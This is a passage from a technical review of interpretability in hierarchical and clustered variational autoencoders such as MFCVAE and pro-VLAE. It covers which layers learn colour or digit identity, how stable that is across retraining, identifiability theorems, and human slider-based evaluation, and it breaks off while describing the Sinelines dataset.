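On two of its three datasets, MFCVAE's layers did not learn the attributes expected from their depth. Zhao and colleagues designed VLAE around the expectation that the deepest layer would learn digit class or object shape and the shallowest would learn colour or stroke width, and Falck and colleagues gave the same reason for building MFCVAE as a ladder. This order would let a reader label the layers before looking at any images. Even without it, a layer could still learn the same attribute every time the model is retrained, which is what the third premise of interpretability requires.

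### The same attributes at opposite depths

Layer 2 is the deeper of MFCVAE's two layers on every dataset, according to the architecture tables in Falck and colleagues' appendix. On MNIST, the encoder computes the layer-1 code after one hidden layer and the layer-2 code after two. On 3DShapes and SVHN, the path to layer 1 has three convolutional layers and the path to layer 2 has four.

Yet layer 2 learned the digit on MNIST and colour on 3DShapes and SVHN. The appendix's instructions for swapping styles between images likewise differ by dataset, exchanging the layer-1 codes on MNIST but the layer-2 codes on the other two.

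Models trained on the same data can learn the same attributes in different layers. On 3DShapes, pro-VLAE learned the three colours in its deepest layer, and scale, orientation and shape in the layer below. *Learning Hierarchical Features with Joint Latent Space Energy-Based Prior* (2023) found the opposite order, with shape, scale and orientation in the deepest layer and the colours in the layers below. Its model has the same encoder and decoder design as pro-VLAE, but uses a learned prior that covers all the layers jointly.

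| Model | Dataset | Number of layers | Colour or stroke width | Digit or shape | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAE | MNIST | 3 | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | All layers together |
| VLAE | SVHN | 4 | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | All layers together |
| VLAC | SVHN | 4 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | All layers together |
| Energy-based prior | 3DShapes | 3 | Layers 1 and 2 | Layer 3 | All layers together |
| Pro-VLAE | MNIST | 3 | Layer 1 or 2 | Layer 3 | Deepest first |
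| Pro-VLAE | 3DShapes | 3 | Layer 3 | Layer 2 | Deepest first |
| MFCVAE | MNIST | 2 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Deepest first |
| MFCVAE | 3DShapes | 2 | Layer 2 | Layer 1 | Deepest first |
| MFCVAE | SVHN | 2 | Layer 2 | Layer 1 | Deepest first |

The models whose layers were all trained together match what Zhao and colleagues expected. Models learned colour in a deeper layer than the digit or shape only when the deepest layer was trained first. This suggests that training order affects which layer learns colour.

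### Training the deepest layer first

Li, Murkute and colleagues introduced this schedule, called progressive training, with pro-VLAE. It works as follows:

1. Train the deepest layer alone, as an ordinary variational autoencoder with few latent variables.
2. Connect the next layer down to the encoder and decoder. Multiply the signals through its new connections by a coefficient $\alpha$ that rises from 0 to 1 over 5,000 training steps.
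3. Continue training every layer connected so far, including the older ones.
4. Repeat until layer 1 is in use.

After $s$ additions, the main part of the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(x|z_L, \dots, z_{L-s})\big] - \beta \sum_{\ell=L-s}^{L} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_\ell|x)\,\|\,p(z_\ell)\big)$$

The gradual start matters because connecting an untrained layer all at once can make the variances of the codes explode. Li, Murkute and colleagues also put a weak KL penalty on layers that are not yet connected. Over 15 trials, training never succeeded without either measure. It succeeded in 67% of trials with the penalty alone, 73% with the gradual start alone and 87% with both.

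Falck and colleagues adapted the schedule for MFCVAE, lengthening the gradual start to 15,000 batches on MNIST and SVHN and shortening it to 2,000 on 3DShapes. Their $\alpha$ scales the new layer's connection to the decoder and its KL penalties, but not the encoder. They dropped the penalty on layers not yet added because it did not make training more stable.

In one pro-VLAE run on 3DShapes, attributes moved between layers. While layer 3 trained alone, it carried 10.59 nats of information and mixed colour, shape and orientation. After layer 2 joined the training, shape and orientation moved to layer 2, which also encoded scale, an attribute the model had not encoded before. Layer 3 fell to 6.94 nats, and layer 2 rose from 0.02 to 5.98.

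These amounts are close to those expected from a clean split. Recording three colours with ten values each takes $3 \ln 10 \approx 6.91$ nats, and recording scale, shape and orientation takes $\ln(8 \times 4 \times 15) \approx 6.17$ nats. Li, Murkute and colleagues describe the schedule as learning the most abstract representation first, but the layer that trained first ended up encoding the colours.

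Neither group tried training the shallowest layer first, so how training order affects which layer learns an attribute can only be inferred by comparing models. The closest comparison is between pro-VLAE and the model with the energy-based prior, which differ in their priors as well as their training schedules.

### How many pixels an attribute changes

The first layer to train learns the digit on MNIST and colour on other datasets, so training order alone does not explain which attribute it learns. It probably learns whatever improves the reconstruction most.

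MFCVAE's decoder for SVHN predicts 3,072 values per image, with a fixed standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.3$. Removing an error of size $d$ from $n$ of these values raises the reconstruction term by

$$\frac{n\,d^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Suppose that knowing the background colour removes an error of 0.2 from three quarters of the values, a gain of about 512 nats. Suppose also that knowing the digit removes an error of 0.4 from 150 values, a gain of about 133 nats. Both gains far exceed the nats needed to store the attribute, so a model with enough capacity will record both. A narrow layer that trains alone should learn the colour first.

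MNIST has no colour, and Falck and colleagues suggest that digit class may account for most of the variation there. The explanation fits every progressively trained model in the table but is untested. One could test it by retraining MFCVAE on greyscale SVHN images and checking whether the digit moves to layer 2.

### How wide each layer is

Falck and colleagues varied the number of latent variables in each layer, in several large searches over settings. The layer for style or colour needed about five latent variables on MNIST and SVHN, and about two on 3DShapes, to separate the attributes well. Batch size, learning rate and the length of the gradual start mattered much less. The number of clusters also mattered much less, to some degree. Falck and colleagues give these ranges as a summary, without scores for the numbers of latent variables that failed.

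A plausible reason for the narrow range is that a layer with too few latent variables can't represent its attribute, while one with too many can also represent part of another attribute. Two variables suit a single colour because hues form a circle, which fits in two dimensions.

On SVHN and 3DShapes, the layer that trains first is also much narrower than the other (7 latent variables versus 22, and 2 versus 20), so either its training order or its width could explain why it learned colour. Swapping the widths while keeping the training order would separate the two explanations, but Falck and colleagues do not report this experiment. On MNIST, both layers have five latent variables, so a difference in width can't explain why layer 2 learned the digit.

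Li, Murkute and colleagues provide more direct evidence that width matters. They trained three-layer models on 3DShapes with two latent variables per layer, using three random starts. Layer 1 carried an average of 5.80 nats, whereas it had been empty in the model with three variables per layer. The layers' separate amounts added up to 19.29 nats, but they carried only 13.07 jointly, so the narrower layers shared a lot of information. The amount in the deepest layer varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.37 nats.

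On MNIST, stroke width appeared in layer 2 of a pro-VLAE with three latent variables per layer, but in layer 1 of one with two. Li, Murkute and colleagues identified the attributes by eye and show only one model for each setting, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

*Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs* (2025) calls the division of latent variables among layers critical but underexplored. It reports that tuning this division consistently improved the detection of inputs unlike the training data. The models it tested are stacked hierarchies, and detecting such inputs doesn't reveal which attribute each layer holds. Liu and Han's scores for ladders on 3DShapes also depended heavily on the division.

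Groups of latent variables can specialise in a single attribute without being at different depths in the network. Some groups did so in LBM-VAE, the model of Essalih and colleagues, which forms its groups through the prior.

### Ten runs of three designs

Falck and colleagues tested stability by training three versions of MFCVAE on MNIST, ten times each. In the first version, both layers branch from the same hidden network and enter the decoder at the same depth. The second is a ladder whose layers are all trained together, and the third is a ladder trained progressively.

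The shared network's accuracy at matching digits varied widely between runs. The ladder did considerably better but still varied. Only the progressively trained ladder was stable, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. Falck and colleagues show this comparison for one configuration on MNIST and say they saw the same pattern on the other datasets and with other settings.

Symmetry may partly explain why the shared network is unstable. Both layers have five latent variables and 25 components on MNIST, so swapping them throughout the model leaves the objective unchanged, and only the random start can determine which layer learns the digit. A ladder breaks the symmetry by giving the layers different depths, and progressive training breaks it further by starting to train one layer before the other. Symmetry can't be the whole explanation, because a single-layer version of the shared network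 was also unstable.

Accuracy varied little across the final models, which suggests that attributes return to the same layer when the model is retrained. On SVHN, layer 1's digit accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.93 points over ten runs. If the layers had swapped attributes in just one run, layer 1's accuracy in that run would have dropped to roughly 20%, and the standard deviation would have been about 11 points. The same reasoning applies to 3DShapes, where colour accuracy varied by 1.1 points or less. This reasoning assumes that Falck and colleagues scored the same layer in every run, as their description implies.

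This is good evidence for the third premise at the level of layers, as long as the data, network and settings stay the same. Someone who has found MFCVAE's colour layer on SVHN can expect colour to be in the same layer after retraining, but not after switching to MNIST or training the ladder differently.

Retraining can also give each layer a similar amount of information. In three-layer pro-VLAE models of MNIST with three latent variables per layer, layer 3, the deepest, averaged 9.91 nats, layer 2 averaged 8.09 and layer 1 averaged 6.27, with standard deviations of at most 0.07 over three runs. With one variable per layer, the standard deviations rose to between 0.75 and 0.98. In these narrower models, layer 2 averaged 4.99 nats and layer 3 only 3.88, which contradicts the conclusion of Li, Murkute and colleagues that deeper layers always carry more. These figures don't identify the attributes,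 so a layer could carry the same number of nats in two runs but encode different attributes.

### Choices made after seeing the results

The shared network can occasionally separate digit and style as well as the ladder does. Falck and colleagues show one such model and say they picked it from over 100 runs. An outcome that occurs in 3% of runs has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100, so the example doesn't show how often a user should expect this result. They argue that papers should report the spread over runs instead of the best result, as they do for their main models.

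Falck and colleagues also selected their settings. They searched over widths and other settings, judging each model by how well its images appeared to separate the attributes and, where labels existed, by its accuracy on the training labels. The ten final runs therefore measure how stable a chosen configuration is, not how often someone without labels would find such a configuration. Falck and colleagues list the lack of a way to choose settings without labels as an important limitation. Single-layer models have a similar problem. A large 2019 study of them found that random starts and settings often mattered more than the choice of method.

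Willetts and colleagues also relied on earlier results when they put VLAC's 50 clusters in the layer that had encoded the digit in a plain VLAE. This makes the digit clusters less of a discovery, but there is some evidence that the same layer learns the digit each time. The digit stayed in layer 3 when they replaced the prior, and Zhao and colleagues had found it in layer 3 of their own four-layer model. Putting the 50 clusters in layer 2 or layer 4 would have tested whether clusters can cause a different layer to encode the digit.

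Pro-VLAE's disentanglement scores involve a milder kind of selection. Li, Murkute and colleagues trained each model three to five times per setting and averaged the best three scores. With five runs and normally distributed scores, this raises the average by about 0.55 standard deviations. They treated the competing models the same way, so the comparison between models is less biased than the individual scores. However, averaging the best runs still favours models whose results vary more.

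### Matching latent variables between runs

Even when two runs learn the same attributes, they can number the latent variables differently, a problem known as label switching. Averaging the runs variable by variable would then mix unrelated attributes.

*A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* offers a way to match them. It introduces bfVAE, a single-layer model that penalises dependence between latent variables and keeps the KL penalty near a target that grows during training. The matching procedure has five steps:

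1. Train the model several times. In each run, sweep every latent variable and record how much each output feature varies in response.
2. Split each run's variables into an informative and an uninformative group, according to their average KL penalty.
3. Take the run with the most informative variables as the reference.
4. Correlate the response pattern of each informative variable in the reference with those in another run. Match the pair with the highest correlation, set it aside and repeat until the best remaining correlation is below a threshold.
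5. Match the leftover variables at random, renumber them all and average the runs.

The second step can be easy. In one run on MNIST, seven of 15 variables had an average penalty of about 8 nats, while the other eight had about 0.003. The response pattern records only how much each feature varies, so it also doesn't matter if a variable thickens strokes in one run and thins them in another.

The fourth step is greedy and can miss the best overall matching. Suppose variable A correlates at 0.9 with variable a and 0.8 with b, while variable B correlates at 0.8 with a and 0.1 with b. The procedure matches A with a, which leaves B and b, whose correlation is below the 0.5 threshold used for most of the datasets. Matching A with b and B with a would give two correlations of 0.8. The Hungarian algorithm would find this solution, but the paper leaves comparing the two methods to future work.

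Over ten runs on each of two synthetic tabular datasets, bfVAE found the correct number of factors (four and six), and the averaged response patterns closely matched the true links between factors and features. Factors are harder to match in images because different attributes can affect the same pixels. Slant and stroke width both change the edges of a digit, for instance, so their response patterns may correlate. The matching threshold for MNIST was only 0.3, which makes false matches more likely.

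The averages also don't show how well the runs agreed. Matching pairs the most similar variables across runs, and a variable that appears in only one run gets a random partner. The correlation of each matched pair and the number of variables left over would measure stability more directly.

The procedure matches single latent variables, so it would have to be adapted to match clusters in VLAC or MFCVAE. One way is to count how many images each cluster in one run shares with each cluster in another, then find the one-to-one matching that covers the most images. High digit accuracy in both runs would not guarantee a good match. If one run splits the 1s into two equal clusters by slant and another splits them into two equal clusters by thickness, every cluster contains only 1s, but the best matching covers only half of them when slant and thickness are independent. Neither Willetts and colleagues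 nor Falck and colleagues report such a comparison, so it is unknown how far individual clusters recur across runs.

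## Whether the data determine the latent variables

Retraining a model can produce different latent variables for two reasons. Training may stop at a poor solution, or several sets of latent variables may fit the data equally well. More images and better optimisation can fix the first problem but not the second. A model is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines its latent variables, up to stated transformations.

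Suppose a model draws codes $z$ from a prior and decodes them into images with $f$. The model is identifiable up to a class of transformations if every other model that produces the same distribution of images, with codes $z'$ and decoder $f'$, satisfies $z' = h(z)$ and $f' = f \circ h^{-1}$ for some $h$ in that class. A person can read more from the codes when the class is smaller.

| Allowed transformation | Form | What every rival shares |
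|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | $z' = h(z)$ | Which codes differ from one another |
| Affine map | $z' = Az + b$, with $A$ invertible | The components, their shares and their members |
| Permutation, scaling and translation | $z'_i = a_i z_{\pi(i)} + b_i$ | Each latent variable, apart from its position, unit and zero point |

### Rotating a Gaussian prior

Suppose $z_1$ sets a digit's stroke width, $z_2$ sets its slant, and the prior makes them independent standard Gaussians. Their joint density is

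$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}$$

It depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the codes does not change it. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt 2}$$

A new decoder can undo the rotation and then apply the old decoder. In this new model, raising $z_1'$ by 1 raises both width and slant by 0.71. But the new model generates the same images with the same frequencies as the old one, so no number of images is enough to tell which model is right.

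VLAE, the ladder without clusters, has one standard Gaussian prior over all its layers, so $z_1$ and $z_2$ could belong to different layers, and the rotation would then mix those layers. Only the decoder can prevent this, and only if layer 1's networks are too shallow to generate both attributes.

Training can also favour some latent axes over others, even when the likelihood is the same for all of them. The evidence lower bound relies on an encoder whose noise is uncorrelated between latent variables. If the noise is larger for width than for slant, rotating the codes to mix the two makes the noise correlated, and the encoder can no longer represent it. The favoured axes need not match the properties people would name.

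### The theorem and experiment of Locatello and colleagues

The trick does not depend on the Gaussian's round shape. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that it works for any prior with a density in which two or more latent variables are independent. For every such prior, infinitely many invertible maps keep the distribution of the codes the same while making each new latent variable depend on all the old ones. Their construction has four steps:

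1. Replace each latent variable by the probability of drawing a smaller value, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each uniform variable into a standard Gaussian.
3. Multiply the result by an orthogonal matrix without zero entries, such as a 45-degree rotation.
4. Reverse step 2 and then step 1.

If the latent variables are already uniform, the code $(0.5, 0.9)$ becomes $(0, 1.28)$ in step 2, $(0.91, 0.91)$ after the rotation and $(0.82, 0.82)$ at the end. The code $(0.5, 0.5)$ does not change. So changing only the second old variable from 0.9 to 0.5 changes both new variables.

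Images alone therefore aren't enough to distinguish a model with separate attributes from one that mixes them completely. Locatello and colleagues leave open that separation is possible in practice, but conclude that it has to come from restrictions on the model that happen to suit the data. They say researchers should state these restrictions openly.

They then tested whether existing methods supply useful restrictions. They trained more than 12,000 models, combining six training objectives, six penalty strengths, seven datasets and 50 random starts. All the models had the same network and ten latent variables. On average, the objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. The objective and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random start accounted for the rest. Because of the random start, a model with a poor setting often scored higher than one with a good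 setting.

Someone without labels would also struggle to pick out the good runs. None of reconstruction error, the KL penalty, the evidence lower bound or total correlation helped to identify them. Locatello and colleagues also compared the setting that had scored best in one run with a randomly chosen model. With the same metric and dataset but a new random seed, the chosen setting did at least as well in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when they changed the metric as well.

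The penalties made codes sampled from the encoder mostly uncorrelated, as intended. But people usually read the encoder's means instead of its samples, and with β-VAE and β-TCVAE, stronger penalties made the means more correlated. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), added an eighth dataset, brought the total to more than 14,000 models, and had the same main conclusions.

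All these models have a single layer and a standard Gaussian prior. They show how little the data determine the latent variables without clusters or a ladder, but not how much either one helps.

### How clusters rule out rotations

Most rotations change a mixture prior because it is not rotationally symmetric. For example, a model might have two layers with one latent variable each. Layer 1 records whether a digit is a 3 or an 8, and layer 2 records whether it is red or blue. Each layer has two equally common components, centred at $-2$ and $2$, with standard deviation 0.5. The codes then form four equally common clusters at $(\pm 2, \pm 2)$, the corners of a square.

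A 45-degree rotation moves the clusters to $(\pm 2.83, 0)$ and $(0, \pm 2.83)$. Each latent variable now has three peaks, and the layers depend on each other, because when one is near 2.83, the other has to be near 0. A prior with independent layers and the same peaks would have nine clusters instead of four. It would put a sixteenth of its codes near $(2.83, 2.83)$, where there are no rotated codes. A model with independent layers therefore can't use the rotated codes and still match the data.

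A 90-degree rotation moves every cluster to another's position. It swaps the layers and flips the sign of one, and the layers remain independent. The square has eight symmetries, including reflections, and each only swaps layers or flips signs. A reader would have to check which layer holds the colour and which side is red, but each layer would still hold one attribute.

This protection comes from the independent layers, not from the clusters alone. VaDE has only one layer, so it could place four components at the rotated centres as easily as at the original ones.

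The theorem of Locatello and colleagues applies even when the layers are independent. The two latent variables in the example are independent, so the four-step construction works on them too. It bends the space of codes rather than just rotating it, and an unrestricted decoder can always undo the bending. Ruling out the resulting alternative models requires restricting the decoder.

### The conditions of Kivva and colleagues

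Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, showed identifiability from the images alone, under a restriction that many common networks satisfy. Earlier guarantees, starting with a model called iVAE, also required an extra observation for each image, such as its class label.

The models have the form $x = f(z) + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has a known distribution and there are at most as many latent variables as pixels. The decoder $f$ must be piecewise affine, meaning that the space of codes divides into regions and the decoder is an affine function within each. Networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, have this form. The prior must be a mixture of Gaussians, but the number of components can be unknown. Further assumptions give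 stronger results.

| Further assumption | Meaning | What the data then determine |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly injective decoder | Some patch of images has exactly one code for each image, and almost no image has infinitely many codes | The distribution of codes, up to an affine map |
| Continuous, injective decoder | The decoder has no jumps, and no two codes give the same image | The decoder as well, up to an affine map |
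| Distinct variance ratios | Latent variables are independent within each component, and two components exist whose variances have a different ratio for every latent variable | The distribution of codes, up to permutation, scaling and translation |
| Distinguishable clusterings | Different components give different codes, no clustering could split into several, and no clustering affects only latent variables that another one also affects | The number of clusterings, the number of components in each and how often they occur together |

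The affine result holds because the density of a Gaussian mixture is so smooth that its values on any small region determine it everywhere. On a small enough patch of images, the decoders of the model and its rival are both affine and invertible, so each turns its prior into a Gaussian mixture there. The two mixtures agree on the patch, so they agree everywhere. Applying one affine decoder and then inverting the other therefore gives an affine map from one prior to the other.

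No stronger guarantee is possible without further assumptions, because any invertible affine map turns a Gaussian mixture into another Gaussian mixture, and a decoder can undo the map while remaining piecewise affine.

Variance ratios help identify the axes of the latent variables. Suppose one component has variances of 1 and 1, and another has variances of 4 and 9. A rotation leaves the first component round but tilts the second, and the axes of the tilted ellipse show the directions of the original latent variables. If the second component had variances of 4 and 4, it would be round too, and its shape would not identify the axes. The four clusters at $(\pm 2, \pm 2)$ have equal variances and so fail this condition, but their independent layers rule out the rotation. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

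Kivva and colleagues present MFCVAE as a special case of their theory. They conclude that if the latent variables are uncorrelated within each of its components, the data determine the number of layers, the number of components in each layer, and the codes up to permutation, scaling and translation. Uncorrelated components don't guarantee distinct variance ratios, but learned variances are almost never exactly equal, so a trained MFCVAE will usually meet this condition, though perhaps only narrowly.

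VLAC's SVHN models, by contrast, have two or three layers with a single component, and in those layers every variance ratio is 1. Two latent variables from such layers can therefore be rotated into each other without changing the prior, like stroke width and slant, even if they belong to different layers.

The theory also treats the decoder as a single function, regardless of the depth at which each layer enters it. It can therefore show which latent variables share a clustering, but not which clustering will be nearest the image.

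### What survives an affine map

An affine map changes the density of every component by the same factor at corresponding points. The probability $p(c|z)$ that a code belongs to a component therefore stays the same, as do the number of components and their proportions. If cluster 12 holds red 3s in one model, some cluster holds the same red 3s in every model related to it by an affine map. *Latent Class Mixed Model Variational Autoencoders for Scalable Phenotyping of Health Trajectories* (2026), which groups patients by how their health changes over time, uses this point to sketch an argument that an affine ambiguity would change the latent coordinates but not the groups, their proportions or each group's typical course.

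The data may not determine individual latent variables. If a one-layer model places its four clusters at the rotated centres, each cluster still contains one digit in one colour, but varying either latent variable changes both the digit and the colour. An affine map may also combine a variable from layer 1 with one from layer 2, so the boundary between layers can be lost.

The positions of the clusters preserve some of the layered structure. Affine maps keep parallel lines parallel, so the step from red 3s to blue 3s still has the same length and direction as the step from red 8s to blue 8s. A person who noticed this could reconstruct the grid of digits and colours, but only by comparing clusters.

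### Tests on trained models

The experiments of Kivva and colleagues fit the affine guarantee better than the stronger one. They first built 50 tiny models, each with two or three components and a decoder of at most two ReLUs, and searched a grid over all the parameters. In every case, the true parameters gave the best likelihood, and any ties were affine copies of them or involved parameters that had no effect. This held even though they did not check that the decoders were injective.

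They then trained VaDE five times on each of several artificial datasets and compared the codes from different runs. Their main measure was the average correlation between paired latent variables from two runs. On three datasets made of randomly placed parallelograms, the average correlation was between 0.83 and 0.91. After they aligned the runs with the best affine map, it rose to 0.99.

However, the components can differ even when the correlation is high. Kivva and colleagues also measured the distance between the aligned mixtures, which is 0 for identical mixtures and about 1.4 for equally concentrated mixtures that don't overlap. The distance averaged 0.12 and 0.15 on two of the datasets but 0.58 on the third, where the correlation was also 0.99.

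Kivva and colleagues trained MFCVAE on MNIST ten times with each of several networks. The average correlation between runs was about 0.7 before alignment and between 0.86 and 0.94 after it. They regard these figures as confirming the theory, and the figures do roughly support the affine guarantee. But if the data determined each latent variable up to permutation and scaling, and training found the optimum, the correlation before alignment would be 1. At 0.7, a latent variable in one run accounts for only about half the variance of its counterpart in another.

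For comparison, they trained iVAE with the true digit labels, which gave 0.64 to 0.67 before alignment and about 0.88 after it. Labels therefore did not make the codes more stable. The MFCVAE networks in this test were plain chains ending in five latent variables with 25 components, which suggests they had only one layer. If so, the test does not measure whether the boundary between layers recurs.

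### From the theorem to a trained model

Identifiability assumes that the distribution of images is known exactly, but a model is trained on a finite sample. For a family of one-dimensional models, *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) calculated how many examples a statistical test needs to tell the true decoder from a rival. The number rose from 29 to 29,211 as the prior's distance from perfect symmetry fell from 0.64 to 0.02. A model can therefore be identifiable in theory even when a dataset as large as MNIST is barely large enough to distinguish it from a rival.

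The results of Kivva and colleagues also may not apply to trained models, because they concern the highest possible likelihood. Training maximises a lower bound on the likelihood and may stop before reaching its peak. Even their tiny models often had several local optima.

The prior and decoder may also be wrong for the data. Nothing suggests that photographs of house numbers come from a Gaussian mixture and a ReLU network. On MNIST, the assumption of independent layers conflicts with the link between digit and width. If no setting of the model reproduces the data exactly, the theorem does not apply, and two imperfect models may fit equally well with different codes. A practical model can easily fall outside the theorem's conditions. The decoder in the health study, for example, uses a smooth alternative to the ReLU, so it is not piecewise affine. The argument also requires a known noise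 variance and an injective decoder.

Even weak injectivity fails if a latent variable collapses, because the decoder ignores that variable and every image then has infinitely many codes. Removing the collapsed variable may restore weak injectivity. Kivva and colleagues show that ReLU decoders almost always have one code for almost every image if no layer is narrower than the one before it and the decoder keeps all the dimensions of the code. One of the decoders they trained on MNIST narrows from 512 units to 256, so this result does not cover it.

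If the decoder folds the space of codes, different priors can produce the same data. Suppose $f(z) = |z|$ and the prior has three equally common components at $-2$, $-1$ and $3$. Moving the middle component from $-1$ to $1$ changes the spacing of the clusters but not the output. Even the number of clusters can be left undetermined. In Wu's example, which uses the same decoder, a prior with components at $-2$ and $2$ produces the same data as a prior with a single component at $2$.

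### Symmetric clusters and scrambled attributes

When the clusters are equally common, layer 2 could also learn a less obvious grouping. In the example with red and blue 3s and 8s, it could sort by colour, or it could put red 3s and blue 8s in one component and blue 3s and red 8s in the other. Each of these mixed components holds half the images of each digit, so this grouping, like colour, is independent of the digit. A model that used it would have exactly the same prior, with four clusters at $(\pm 2, \pm 2)$, but its second layer would not be interpretable.

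Requiring the decoder to be continuous excludes this alternative, which reverses the meaning of layer 2 abruptly where layer 1 crosses zero. But only about one code in 17,000 lies within 0.1 of that line, so a continuous decoder that made the switch inside this strip would differ from the abrupt one on about four images in a dataset the size of MNIST. When clusters are better separated, fewer codes fall between them, so the data constrain the decoder less there.

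Unequal shares are a stronger safeguard. If 70% of the images of each digit were red, the component for red 3s and blue 8s would contain 70% of the 3s but only 30% of the 8s. The layers would then be dependent, so the prior would exclude the rival. 3DShapes lacks this safeguard because all its combinations are equally common. MFCVAE still sorted that dataset by colour almost perfectly, probably because a decoder that treats colour the same way for every shape is simpler to learn.

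Wu's theory deals with this kind of symmetry directly. It drops the requirements that the decoder be continuous and injective, and replaces them with three conditions:

- No affine map other than the identity turns the prior into itself.
- Every affine piece of the decoder has a boundary, in the space of images, where it alone starts or stops contributing.
- No two pairings of a decoder piece with a component produce the same Gaussian.

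Together, these conditions determine the prior and the decoder up to a shared affine map, and distinct variance ratios again reduce the ambiguity to permutation, scaling and translation. Four equal clusters arranged in a square violate the condition on the prior because the arrangement has eight symmetries. Wu also proved that whenever a Gaussian mixture has such a symmetry, an alternative model can apply it to one part of the space of codes and not the rest, which produces the scrambled layer.

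Randomly chosen priors almost always satisfy the symmetry condition, and Wu suggests measuring how close a trained model comes to violating each condition. But the ordinary training objective doesn't enforce any of the conditions. Wu's theorems also require as many latent variables as observed values, so they don't cover MFCVAE's model of SVHN, which has 29 latent variables for 3,072 pixel values.

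### Priors without a fixed form

Black-and-white pixels don't fit the formula $f(z) + \varepsilon$, because each pixel is either on or off. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, studied binary data with a simple decoder:

$$P(x_j = 1 \mid z) = s(\beta_j + \alpha_j^\top z), \qquad j = 1, \dots, p$$

Here $p$ is the number of observed values, $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are the parameters for value $j$, and $s$ is a known increasing function with outputs between 0 and 1. The prior can have any shape, so the model does not have to assume clusters that may not exist.

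This freedom rules out exact identifiability. For almost every choice of parameters, a change to the prior can offset a small change to the decoder, leaving the distribution of the data the same. Fixing the mean, variance and any finite number of further moments of the prior doesn't restore identifiability.

The remaining ambiguity is small when there are many observed values. After standardising the codes, Cui and Xu proved that the parameters of two models with the same data distribution can differ, apart from a rotation, by at most

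$$C\, e^{-c(\log p)^2}$$

for some positive constants $C$ and $c$. This bound shrinks faster than any power of $1/p$, which is encouraging for images, since they contain many pixels. But the constants are unspecified, so the bound gives no figure for MNIST's 784 pixels, and the result covers one layer of weights instead of a deep decoder.

The exception for rotations also matters more to someone interpreting the latent variables than to a statistician. A rotation preserves clusters but can mix digit and colour in a single variable, so a guarantee that determines everything except the rotation still leaves individual latent variables undetermined.

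### Determined variables without names

All these guarantees compare models with each other, not with the words people use. Suppose writers fall into two groups that differ slightly in slant, pressure and stroke curvature because of how they learned to write. The data could determine a cluster for each group exactly, and both clusters could recur in every run, yet a person looking at the images might find no name for them. Conversely, stroke width and slant are easy to name, but under a Gaussian prior the data don't determine them separately.

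In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried to bring the two closer together by using hierarchies whose levels depend on each other. In their theory, a high-level concept is an effect of its parts. For example, "bicycle" applies only when wheels, frame and handlebars are arranged in the right way, so knowing that an image shows a bicycle makes the positions of its parts depend on each other. Kong, Xie and colleagues assume that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data, a principle called causal minimality. In practice, this means that each concept has few direct links to others.

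They proved that, under this and several other conditions, each learned variable is an invertible function of a single true one. One of the other conditions is that the concepts at each level, together with independent noise, correspond smoothly and one-to-one with images. The result is stronger than an affine guarantee for reading single variables because it rules out mixing them, but weaker in that it allows nonlinear distortion of each variable's scale.

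Kong and colleagues applied the idea to large text-to-image diffusion models, treating the denoising steps as levels of the hierarchy. Features from very noisy steps represent abstract concepts, and those from nearly clean steps represent details. The researchers imposed sparsity on these features to extract graphs of linked concepts, which they used to steer the generated images. The steering is evidence that the features affect the output, but it does not establish that they are the true variables of the theorem, because the researchers imposed the sparsity and nobody knows whether the process behind real photographs is equally sparse.

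## Whether people can understand and use the latent variables

The fourth premise of interpretability is that a person can use the structure to predict what the model does. This has to be tested with people, but few researchers have done so. Most rely on disentanglement scores such as DCI and MIG, which compare the latent variables with a list of known attributes.

### What the scores leave out

Researchers originally judged disentanglement by eye, according to *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020). In *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), Kim and Mnih objected that comparing algorithms fairly this way would require someone to inspect sweeps for many images, random starts and stages of training, which they considered too slow and too subjective.

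Scores are faster, but they can miss obvious failures. Kim and Mnih describe a model that didn't capture the orientation of shapes and still got a perfect score on an earlier metric. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) reports almost perfect scores for models of images with five factors, although sweeps showed that the models had generally learned only two of the five well. Joshi and colleagues got a perfect DCI-D score from artificial codes that had lost nine of ten factors, because DCI-D doesn't penalise missing factors.

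Almost all of these scores also require the true value of every attribute, which real datasets rarely provide. And a high score doesn't show that anyone understands the model. In 2021, Ross, Chen and colleagues wrote in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* that they knew of no work that had compared the scores with human understanding.

### Matching a target with sliders

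Ross and colleagues proposed a task in which people operate the decoder themselves:

1. Take the codes $z$ and $z'$ of two images that the model did not see in training.
2. Show the decoded images $g(z)$ and $g(z')$ as the starting image and the target.
3. Give the user one control for each latent variable in $z$, and update the image as the user moves the controls.
4. End the question when the distance $d\big(g(z), g(z')\big)$ falls to a threshold $\epsilon$. After 30 or 45 seconds of active effort, the user may skip it.

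For handwritten digits, the distance is the number of pixels that are white in only one of the two images, divided by the number that are white in at least one. The threshold is 0.25, so two images with 100 white pixels each must share at least 86. The screen shows the current match as a percentage. Ross and colleagues expected that people could finish the task without understanding the model, but would be faster and more reliable if they understood it.

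They first used two datasets with five known factors each. One was dSprites, where the factors are shape, size, rotation and two coordinates. The other, Sinelines, contains curves of 64 points that add a straight line to a sine wave:

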